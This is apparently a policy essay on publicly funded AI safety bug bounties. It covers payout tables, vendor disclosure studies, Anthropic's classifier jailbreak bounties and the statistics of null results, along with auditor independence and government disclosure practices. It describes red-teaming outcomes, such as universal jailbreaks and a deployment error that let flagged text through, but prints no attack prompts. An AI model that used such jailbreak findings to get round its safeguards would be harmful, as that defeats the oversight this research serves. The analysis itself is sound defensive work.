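|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2026) | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Not its purpose |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | $7,500 | Out of scope |
| OpenAI biology bounty (July 2026) | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks only, for selected hunters |
| Anthropic model safety bounty (March 2026) | $35,000 | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, for selected hunters |
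| Google AI bounty (October 2025) | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Out of scope |

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* reports that Google rejects jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This makes sense in ordinary security, where a person who attacks only their own account harms no one else. But a user who gets help with a weapon can hurt people outside the session, and the argument for public money is based on the harm to those people.

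### Policies across the wider industry

The table covers three unusually large companies. The best evidence for the wider industry is a study of 264 AI vendors by Piao, Li and Woods, which found that 36% had no established vulnerability disclosure policy. It was published as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (earlier version: *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*).

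This figure refers to 96 companies for which the researchers could find no way to report a flaw of any kind, not even a security email address. Only seven other vendors explicitly refused reports about AI, so the figure should not be read as the share that refuse them. Less prominent vendors also lacked a reporting channel more often. Of the companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had none, compared with 8% of the companies that provide models.

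The figures on scope are more relevant to public funding. Three of the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. For harmful or insecure output, 10 vendors accepted it and 12 excluded it. By contrast, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern at OpenAI and Google, which pay hunters mainly for flaws that expose customers or the company.

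*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* compares vendors' policies with a public database of AI incidents. Toxic content and false or misleading information accounted for 47% of the reported incidents, yet only a minority of vendors treated unsafe content as a flaw that people could report. The database relies heavily on the news media and counts incidents without weighing their severity. The comparison suggests that vendors neglect some harms the public notices, but it cannot show how much a government should pay to find them.

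Companies' policies also change quickly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI has since started paying for them too. The comparison listed no bounty for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

### Whether higher rewards would find more flaws

In June 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticised OpenAI's safety programme for paying too little. By the post's count, the programme had rewarded six flaws since July 2025, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum.

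The starting date is doubtful, because OpenAI announced the public launch on 25 March 2026. Unless the programme had already been running privately, the six rewards came in about three months, not a year. The count is plausible, since the news site DIGIT found two rewards, averaging $500, on the programme's Bugcrowd page a few days after the launch. OpenAI's security bounty had by then rewarded 417 flaws. Its payouts averaged $590.95 over the previous three months, although its maximum was $100,000, so a low average doesn't show that a safety programme pays unusually little.

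According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules to keep payouts down. Higher rewards would draw more attention to the programme, but they would do little about how the rules were interpreted unless someone other than OpenAI judged the reports.

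Hunters will sometimes do a lot of work for a small chance of a prize. Anthropic estimates that in an early bounty on its classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. One full prize would have been less than $5 per hour of the group's work. At a notional $100 an hour, that work was worth at least $300,000. People evidently take part for reasons besides the expected payment, such as curiosity, reputation or overconfidence about winning. A government might therefore need to offer less than the invented example implies, though unpaid enthusiasm is less dependable for tedious work or for harms that few hunters find interesting.

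A larger reward also attracts bad reports. The open-source project curl, which makes a data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable submissions, many written with AI, Clubic reports. In the invented example, 200 worthless reports that cost $500 each to check would add $100,000 in costs, reducing the net benefit of a single hunt from $180,000 to $80,000. A government that funds rewards but not the checking of reports could make a programme worse.

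### Developers' own reasons to find flaws

A developer has good reasons to prevent misuse even when the victims are strangers, because it could face lawsuits, new regulation or a scandal, and its staff may care about the harm. OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix security weaknesses, and has since brought in an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, to test its defences, according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. If the law made the developer in the invented example pay for all the damage to others, the developer would be willing to offer up to $2.1 million, and there would no longer be a case for a public top-up.

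A developer's reasons to pay for safety testing weaken when nobody can trace the damage to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. Testing also competes with other uses of the same staff and computers. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. That example concerns research rather than bounties, but it is a reason not to assume that a wealthy company will spend what it can afford on safety.

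Arbel answers the objection that rich companies need no subsidy by comparing AI safety with the American tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He admits that it is hard to tell real safety spending from general work on capabilities, which makes a tax credit for safety open to abuse. A bounty largely avoids this problem because it pays for a demonstrated flaw, whatever the hunter spent. The money also goes to the hunter, though the developer still benefits by learning about a flaw in its product at public expense.

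A more serious worry is that public money could displace private money. If the developer in the invented example expected the government to pay the whole $300,000, it could withdraw its own $100,000, and the public would pay more for the same hunt. The government could match the developer's money, for example by adding two dollars for every dollar the developer offers, but matching sends the most public money to companies that already run generous programmes and none to those that offer nothing. It could instead concentrate on flaws that companies exclude from their programmes. A public reward for taking over ChatGPT accounts would mostly replace OpenAI's money, whereas a reward for dangerous jailbreaks on Google's models would replace little private money.

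### Whether staff would find more for the same money

The government could instead hire the hunter. In the invented example, paying her $30,000 for her time has the same expected cost as offering a $300,000 reward that she has a 10% chance of winning. A bounty is cheaper only if it attracts people with better chances than those the government would have hired. The bounty may cost more if hunters want extra compensation for the risk of earning nothing.

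*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* cites earlier research that found bounties often cost less than a company's own investments in software security. That research predates most bounties on AI models and concerns flaws that are easier to confirm and repair. Employees can also record failed attacks, which bounties do not pay for. Bounties make most sense when the government cannot tell in advance who will succeed, for instance when an attack might draw on a language or profession its staff don't know. For a known danger that requires laboratory knowledge and methodical testing, hiring staff is probably a better use of the money.

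### Flaws that nobody can fix

The hunt in the invented example prevents damage only if someone acts on the result. Leaving triage aside, it would be worth its $30,000 if the flaw had at least a one in seven chance of being fixable. If nobody could fix or contain the flaw, the money would buy only information.

Companies sometimes refuse reports because a flaw can't be patched. Google's policy, for example, says that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found only two instances of AI flaws being excluded for this reason, compared with eight for lack of demonstrable impact. A developer can also reduce the damage without repairing the model, by monitoring for attacks, limiting who may use a feature or delaying a release.

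Anthropic and OpenAI treat unfixable flaws in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic's draft scale can rate a jailbreak as more severe if it has no near-term mitigation. OpenAI asks for practical remediation steps, which makes sense for a company paying for fixes. A government may have more use for reports of flaws that can't be fixed, because it also decides whether to buy a model for its own agencies and what to tell hospitals or schools about it. It should still pay less for a tenth example of a weakness it already knows about, since that would change none of those decisions.

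### Levies or general taxation

Public money could come from a levy on AI developers or from general taxation. With a levy, the companies that create the risk pay for finding the flaws, whereas under general taxation the public pays for the bounties and also bears any damage the flaws cause.

A levy charged only when a hunter succeeds would give the developer a reason to obstruct hunters and dispute their reports. In the invented example, a developer charged for the $200,000 top-up would pay $300,000 if someone found the flaw but lose only $100,000 if nobody did. A flat levy, based on revenue or on the computing power used in training, avoids this problem because the developer pays the same whatever hunters find, but it also gives the developer no extra reason to build a safer model.

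A government would struggle to collect either kind of levy from foreign developers, or to collect a revenue levy from groups that give their models away. General taxation can fund tests of those models too. It is also easier to arrange for a trial programme, because a prize pool as small as that of the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge would hardly justify the work of administering a new tax. A levy becomes more attractive if a programme grows large and permanent.

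### Public money for flaws in other people's code

The European Commission has already paid for reports of flaws in software that it neither wrote nor sold. Its programme, EU-FOSSA (Free and Open Source Software Audit), was a response to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014. Two members of the European Parliament, Julia Reda and Max Andersson, pushed for the funding. After a trial on the VLC media player, the Commission began offering bounties in 2019 for flaws in about fifteen open-source programs, including the password manager KeePass and the remote-login tool PuTTY. Participants reported flaws through commercial platforms and could earn a bonus for supplying a fix.

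PuTTY 0.71, released in March 2019, fixed several security flaws found through the EU-funded bounty, according to its release notes. One of the flaws could have let a malicious server overwrite memory on a user's computer before the user had verified the server's identity. A few months later, the VLC project released a version with more security fixes than any before it, and its leader, Jean-Baptiste Kempf, attributed the number to the Commission's bounty.

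These results support the claim that public money can help uncover flaws and get them fixed, at least in ordinary software. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Volunteers maintained much of the code, so there was no rich owner to subsidise and little private bounty money to displace. The maintainers could also patch the flaws. Most leading AI models belong to wealthy companies, and flaws in these models are harder to repair.

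In his 2014 lecture *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Dan Geer, then the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, proposed that the US government corner the market in software vulnerabilities. It would offer ten times any competing bid and then make every purchase public. Software makers could then repair the flaws, and other countries' secret stockpiles of them would lose their value.

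Geer recognised that his plan would work only if vulnerabilities were sparse enough, and he thought they were. Buying and fixing ten serious holes makes a program much safer if it has twenty, but makes almost no difference if it has twenty thousand. The evidence suggests that vulnerabilities in current AI models are dense, since hunters in the 2025 challenge broke every model repeatedly, often with small variations on the same attack. Publishing a jailbreak before anyone can block it could also help attackers more than defenders. A government that adapted Geer's idea to AI would get more for its money by paying for new types of attack, or for universal jailbreaks, than by buying every successful prompt.

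## What makes a bounty result believable

A government can pay hunters well and still get results that nobody has reason to believe. A result is credible to an audience if that audience has good reason to believe it. A developer's engineers can look up a hunter's conversation in their own logs, while a hospital considering buying the model may have only a press release. If the hospital's managers believe the press release only because they like its logo, their belief doesn't make it credible. Levermore's suggestion that state control adds credibility is therefore incomplete without a specified audience and result.

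An operator can announce four kinds of result:

- a flaw exists;
- the flaw is of a certain severity;
- the developer has fixed the flaw;
- hunters found no serious flaw.

Outsiders can often check for themselves that a flaw exists. They depend much more on the operator to know how severe a flaw is, whether it has been fixed, and whether the model is free of serious flaws.

### Showing that a flaw exists

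If a bounty hunter publishes a prompt that gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's address, anyone with an account can try it. If the prompt works, the result is believable almost regardless of whether a ministry, the developer or an anonymous user published it.

This check is much weaker for rare failures. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 200 tries, 20 reruns have only about a 10% chance of producing them. Someone who thought the report equally likely to be true or invented should still give it about a 47% chance of being true after 20 refusals. A checker would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

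A single transcript isn't enough to show a rare failure, because a bounty hunter could fake it. The hunter should also give the exact prompt, the model version and settings, and the number of tries and successes, and should keep the failed attempts. The version matters because developers update the models they host, so a prompt that fails in June may well have worked in May. The developer's logs can confirm that the conversations took place. If the developer won't release them, a third party with enough access could run the prompt 600 times and publish the number of successes.

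Sometimes outsiders can't rerun anything. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidential biology bounties, even the existence of a flaw rests on the company's word.

### Judging severity and repair

A rerun shows what the model wrote, but not how much harm the answer could do. In the first bounty on its classifiers, Anthropic gave hunters ten forbidden questions. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question and graded the answers. No hunter got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no hunter got more than six. Both results come from the same attacks, and an outsider without expertise in weapons can't tell which threshold matters.

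A developer that pays according to severity saves money by grading flaws as minor. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) reviews a design that, for this reason, has a trusted third party grade the flaws. Ozment notes that the third party will know the product less well than its maker, which makes checking harder. The third party also needs a clear severity scale, as the grading disputes in the Pentagon's bias bounty showed.

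Anyone who has the old prompt can rerun it to check a repair, but a filter that blocks only the exact wording would pass this test. And if the prompt used to work once in 200 tries, it would fail 20 times in a row about 90% of the time even without a repair. OpenAI reports on its safety page for GPT-6 Astra that it tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new automated attacks. That is a sensible combination, but OpenAI did the testing itself. An operator could get better evidence by paying the original hunter to try again with variations of her attack.

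### What silence is worth

A bounty result is hardest to check when hunters report no flaws, because there is no attack to rerun. The value of such a result depends on how likely the hunters were to find a flaw if one existed, and how likely the public was to hear about it.

Suppose 1,000 models each have their own bounty, and 500 of them have a serious flaw. Hunters find the flaw in 400 of those models, and the operators publish half of the finds, so the public hears about 200 flawed models. Of the other 800, 300 also have a flaw, so a model whose bounty led to no published flaw still has a 38% chance of having one.

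The general formula needs three quantities:

- q is the probability, before the bounty, that the model has a serious flaw;
- d is the chance that hunters find the flaw if it exists;
- s is the chance that a find becomes public.

Geer, in *Testing*, uses the medical term "false negative" for a patient who has a disease but tests negative. In a bounty, this can happen because the hunters miss the flaw, with probability 1 − d, or because they find it and nobody publishes it, with probability d(1 − s). These add up to 1 − ds. A sound model always produces silence if nobody publishes false reports. The probability of a flaw, given silence, is therefore

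q(1 − ds) / (q(1 − ds) + 1 − q).

| Chance that hunters find the flaw (d) | Chance that a find becomes public (s) | Probability of a flaw after silence, if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 44% |

If the operator would never publish a find, silence leaves the probability of a flaw at 50%, however good the hunters were. An honest operator with a weak bounty also provides little reassurance. Silence from an honest operator whose bounty has a 20% chance of finding the flaw is weaker evidence of safety than silence from an operator who hides half the finds but whose bounty has an 80% chance. The strength of the evidence depends only on the product of d, the chance that hunters find the flaw, and s, the chance that the operator publishes the find.

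An operator that wants a clean result does best with a weak bounty. With q at 0.5 and full publication, a bounty with d at 0.2 produces no published findings 90% of the time, compared with 60% when d is 0.8. If the audience can't tell the two bounties apart, the operator gains nothing by paying for the better one. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Haroon Meer made a similar complaint in 2012 about penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their systems. He called it a "market for lemons" because buyers can't tell good tests from bad ones and so offer an average price, which drives the good testers out.

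The newsletter also cites Gary McGraw's "badness-o-meter", a dial for security tests that runs from very bad to "we don't know" and has no setting for "secure". Under the formula, a strong, open bounty with no published flaws does provide some evidence against a flaw, but it can't bring the probability to zero unless hunters are certain to find every serious flaw and the operator is certain to publish it.

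The starting probability of a flaw, q, also matters. Hunters in the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge broke every model, so someone judging a similar agent might set q at 0.9. Even if hunters had an 80% chance of finding an existing flaw (d = 0.8) and all findings were published, a bounty that reported no flaw would still leave a 64% chance that one exists.

The formula simplifies in several ways. It assumes that operators never announce flaws in sound models. If they sometimes did, silence would be slightly weaker evidence of soundness. The formula also uses a single s for all flaws, but an operator may be least willing to publish the worst ones. It treats silence as final, although nobody should expect an announcement during a 90-day embargo. The value of s can be low without bad faith, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a true report also keeps it from the public.

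### Null results in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's published accounts of its own tests show how a null result can mislead even when no one hides anything. For its first classifier bounty, it invited 405 people through HackerOne. Its mean estimate of their effort, based on usage logs and calibrated with participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It reported no universal jailbreak.

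One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced the success to a deployment error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any component. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did, and users of a finished product might not accept that many refusals in exchange for its robustness.

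Testers later found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions in a newer version of the design. Anthropic says the testers reported taking 27 hours on average. The company then built a cheaper two-stage system. The bounty on that system turned up five high-risk flaws in 569,000 queries, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who knew only the bounty's result could have wrongly concluded that the system had none.

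Anthropic's final system did better still, with one high-risk flaw found in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic considers it the most robust system it evaluated, but the difference from the two-stage system could easily be luck. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk flaws on average, and no more than one about half the time.

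Anthropic again reported no universal jailbreak, which in this test meant one that answered all eight questions. Yet the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and a high-risk flaw as an attack that answers more than five of the eight. By the looser definition, the one high-risk flaw might have counted as universal. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) had been disappointed that the first bounty aimed only at a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also have revealed worrying gaps. An operator can turn a successful attack into a null result by tightening the definition, so it should set the definition before the bounty begins.

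### What makes hunters more likely to find a flaw

Higher rewards bring in more people. Ordinary bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, according to Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities. If each hunter has an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw, 100 hunters have a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, and 200 have an 87% chance. But if the second hundred only repeat what the first hundred tried, they add very little.

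Tools may matter as much as money. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the market for undisclosed software flaws, which price alone did not control. In that model, rewarding people for tools and techniques that help find flaws was a more efficient way to deplete attackers' supply of flaws. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system also had automated tools.

Hunters also need time and access. The only universal jailbreak that testers found in another of Anthropic's designs took 100 hours, so a weekend contest would probably have missed it. Access determines which flaws hunters can find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in the Codex desktop app. It required one prompt that got the model to answer five questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. A null result under those terms would be little evidence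 that the same model is safe in another product, or against an attacker who uses a different prompt for each question.

Wider advertising reaches more skilled people but, like a larger reward, it also brings more bad reports. In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, Walshe and Simpson (2022) surveyed and interviewed people who run bounties and disclosure programmes (39 survey responses and eight interviews) and found that large numbers of low-quality reports still used up these organisations' resources. A public call may therefore make it more likely that somebody finds the flaw but less likely that a tired reviewer recognises it. Operators can invite only people with a record of good work, but they then lose outsiders with unexpected ideas.

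Nobody can observe d directly, but an operator could estimate it by having its own staff search separately and comparing the results. If the staff find ten serious flaws and the hunters, without being told about them, find four of the same ten, d is perhaps 40% for flaws of that kind. This estimate is probably too high for the flaws that matter most, because the flaws staff already know about tend to be easier to find.

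### What an unclaimed reward proves

An unclaimed reward might itself measure a system's security. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. A company could offer a fixed reward for every new flaw and repair each one until the reports stopped. It could then claim that breaking its system cost at least as much as the reward, because anyone able to find another flaw for less would have an incentive to do so. Schechter's example was RSA, a security company that offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system.

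If someone sells a working attack for $100, that price is an upper limit on the cost of breaking the system. Schechter pointed out that a company could buy flaws in a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. He wanted a third party to confirm that the attack worked and that the buyer had paid the stated price. The buyer would have to trust the third party to keep the flaw from the competitor, and customers would have to trust its confirmation.

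Ozment analysed a version of this scheme as an auction. The reward starts low, rises until somebody claims it, and then drops back. Because the current reward is public, a drop would reveal that somebody had found a flaw even if the details stayed secret. Ozment also thought the third party should hold the prize money in advance, and the company should commit to a minimum duration or a minimum total payout so that it couldn't stop early to save money. He cautioned that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, since hunters also consider transaction costs and risk.

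The approximation is poor for AI models. Schechter's lower limit applies only after the company has repaired every known flaw, which developers often can't do with jailbreaks. People can't respond to the offer if they haven't heard of it or if the operator rejects their applications. Others may fear losing their accounts if they attack the model. A hunter may also get a better price elsewhere. Ozment warned that a hunter could collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals before the company repaired it, and a slow repair allows more time for this.

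Competition also weakens the inference that an unclaimed reward means the system would cost more than that to break. In the invented example from the discussion of public money, the reward had to be about $300,000 to attract a lone hunter and about $460,000 to attract ten competing hunters. A reward of $400,000 could therefore go unclaimed even though the system cost only about $300,000 to break.

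Attackers can also spread the cost of an attack over many uses. Schechter reasoned that a system that costs $1,000 to break could safely protect $100, but only if a thief couldn't reuse the attack for ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak is valuable because people can reuse it, and once somebody posts it online, other attackers can use it for almost nothing.

The hours hunters spend are another possible measure, but they are hard to interpret. The person who found the high-risk flaw in Anthropic's final system needed 30 hours, while all the testers together spent about 1,736. If an hour is valued at $100, the flaw cost either $3,000 or about $174,000 to find. The cost to break is closer to the lower figure if the finder was unusually skilled and could do it again, and closer to the higher figure if she was lucky.

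### What the operator has to publish

Outsiders can weigh a null result only if they can roughly estimate q, d and s, so the operator has to publish the facts needed to estimate each.

| To estimate | Outsiders need to know |
|---|---|
| How likely a serious flaw was beforehand (q) | The exact model version and safeguards; the definition of a serious flaw; the results of earlier tests |
| How likely hunters were to find it (d) | The reward and payment rules; who could enter and how many took part; their hours, attempts and dates; their tools and access; any protection against bans |
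| How likely a find was to become public (s) | How many reports the operator received, accepted, rejected and withheld, with reasons; who could block publication; when any embargo ends |

Anthropic's papers give many of the facts about d, including the number of attempts and the method of estimating hours. For s, readers mostly have to trust the company to mention its failures, as it did in the footnote about the outside experts. An operator could reduce the need for trust by numbering every report and publishing a list of outcomes. Each hunter could then check that her report was listed with the correct outcome, without anyone revealing the attack.

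Levermore wants judges to publish submissions by default and to justify in public any decision that one is too dangerous to release. He worries that people who would have posted a jailbreak on social media will submit it privately instead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw and, without a bounty, a 30% chance that someone would find and post the flaw if it existed. If nobody posts it, the probability that it exists falls to 41%. If a bounty raises the chance of finding the flaw to 80%, but only a quarter of finds become public, the lack of a public report lowers the probability only to 44%. The public therefore learns slightly less than it would without the bounty, even though the developer learns much more.

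The operator also has to announce the bounty before it begins. Otherwise it could run five bounties in private and publicise only one that found no flaws. Even if each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a flaw in the model, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the five found none.

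## Whether state control makes results more credible

The operator of a bug bounty can hide failed trials or change what counts as a flaw, so outsiders need a reason to trust the operator. Levermore claims that state control gives them one. This claim depends on three premises: a government gains nothing from a clean result, it has a democratic mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it will publish what it finds.

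### Who pays the checker

The best evidence that it matters who pays comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. The plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently making up readings.

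The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

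Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also began to pollute less.

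Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Research on other kinds of inspection supports the same conclusion. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) review this research to work out how outsiders should audit AI. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be no better than a company's audit of itself if the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and limits the scope. They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fee. In a footnote, a year before Levermore, they suggested a bounty like Twitter's, but with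 public bodies in charge instead of the company under test.

### What carries over to a bounty

In a bounty, the judge plays the auditor's role. Hunters are paid for demonstrating flaws, so they are more likely to exaggerate them than to conceal them. A judge who rejects a true report gives the model a false pass. The Gujarat results suggest that the developer should neither choose the judges nor pay them directly, and that a second panel should re-examine a random sample of their decisions.

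Suppose the judges reject 200 reports, and a second panel reviews 40 of them. If the second panel would have accepted eight, then about 40 of the 200 probably deserved a prize, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be from 20 to 70.

Severity ratings are harder to recheck than smoke readings, because two experts can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model's answer is, while two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results. If judges were paid more for agreeing with the second panel, they might start guessing what it would decide.

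The experiment also did not test state control. False passes had happened under the old system even though it was already a state scheme. A court had ordered it, the pollution board certified auditors and could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Under the new system, the central pool held money raised for the study, the researchers assigned the auditors and the colleges did the checking. This took control of the checkers away from the plants without giving it to the state. The experiment is therefore good evidence for taking judging away from developers, but weak evidence for giving it to a ministry.

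### The state's own interests

A government does not sell the model, so it does not profit directly from a clean result. It may still want one if it hopes its AI companies will win customers abroad or if it uses their models itself.

The US testing centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with ensuring safety. The centre also leads a taskforce on national security risks from AI, whose members include experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists strengthening American leadership in AI among the taskforce's aims. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements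 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in the centre's tests.

A department that might buy a model has a good reason to look for flaws before it signs the contract. Once it depends on the model, it may be reluctant to publish flaws, because doing so would embarrass the officials who chose the model and could help people attack the department's systems.

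A government can also be in conflict with a developer. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, also reports that some officials connected the removal with the administration's feud with Anthropic.

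In June the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

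None of this is evidence that CAISI's staff distorted a measurement. But if the centre had reported a serious flaw in an Anthropic model that week, a customer would have had trouble telling whether the feud had influenced the finding.

A developer usually has a worse conflict of interest than a government, because it always benefits from a clean result on its own model. A government's interest varies with the model, and it may have none if its departments don't use the model and it has no dispute with the country that produced it. Premise one is therefore most plausible for the models in which the government has the least at stake.

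### A mandate to set the limit

The case for a democratic mandate is strongest when someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear. Suppose a parliament decides that a standard attack on a public chatbot may produce usable instructions for a nerve agent in at most one of 10,000 attempts. An elected body has a better claim to set that limit than a company does.

The mandate does not help anyone measure whether the chatbot meets the limit. Testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that it does. A ministry that stopped after 1,000 unsuccessful attempts could not rule out a rate of 30 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit.

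A competent public tester can also fail to test for something important. NIST regularly tested face recognition systems for years without measuring how their accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It took an outside audit, Gender Shades, to draw attention to such differences. A bounty could help, since hunters choose what to look for, but only if the state's criteria allow prizes for what they find.

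Government priorities also change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, under President Biden. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

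Elected governments are entitled to make such changes. But a bounty that ignores bias can't show whether a model is biased, and the public may not notice that a finding of "no serious flaws" covers less than it did two years earlier. CAISI is also only indirectly accountable to voters. According to Transformer, no statute sets out its current responsibilities, so a cabinet secretary can change them without a vote in Congress.

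A government could have elected officials choose which harms to test for and set the limits before a bounty opens, then have specialists measure the results and report them even if ministers disliked them. This would keep the benefit of the officials' mandate without relying on them for statistical expertise.

### Whether a state will publish

A government can benefit from keeping a flaw secret, because intelligence agencies use flaws to spy and to attack. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a newly discovered software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017.

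An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies say whether it affects their interests. A board of representatives from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments then considers how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it would be for intelligence. The board either has the maker told about the flaw or restricts the information, and it reconsiders restricted flaws each year. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but agreements with contractors or foreign partners can prevent it.

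The public can see little of how this works in practice. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. In its first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had previously decided to keep secret. It did not report how many it still held.

Keeping a flaw secret can harm the public. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the stolen attack appeared online in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

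China has gone further by requiring private companies to report flaws to the state. Since September 2021, makers of network products, including software, have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of a flaw. The rules restrict publication before a repair is available and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found the Log4Shell flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the affected software, but the company had not promptly told the ministry.

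Microsoft reported in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws during the first year of the rules, and judged the rules a likely reason. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. This evidence concerns timing and opportunity, and does not link a particular company's report to an attack.

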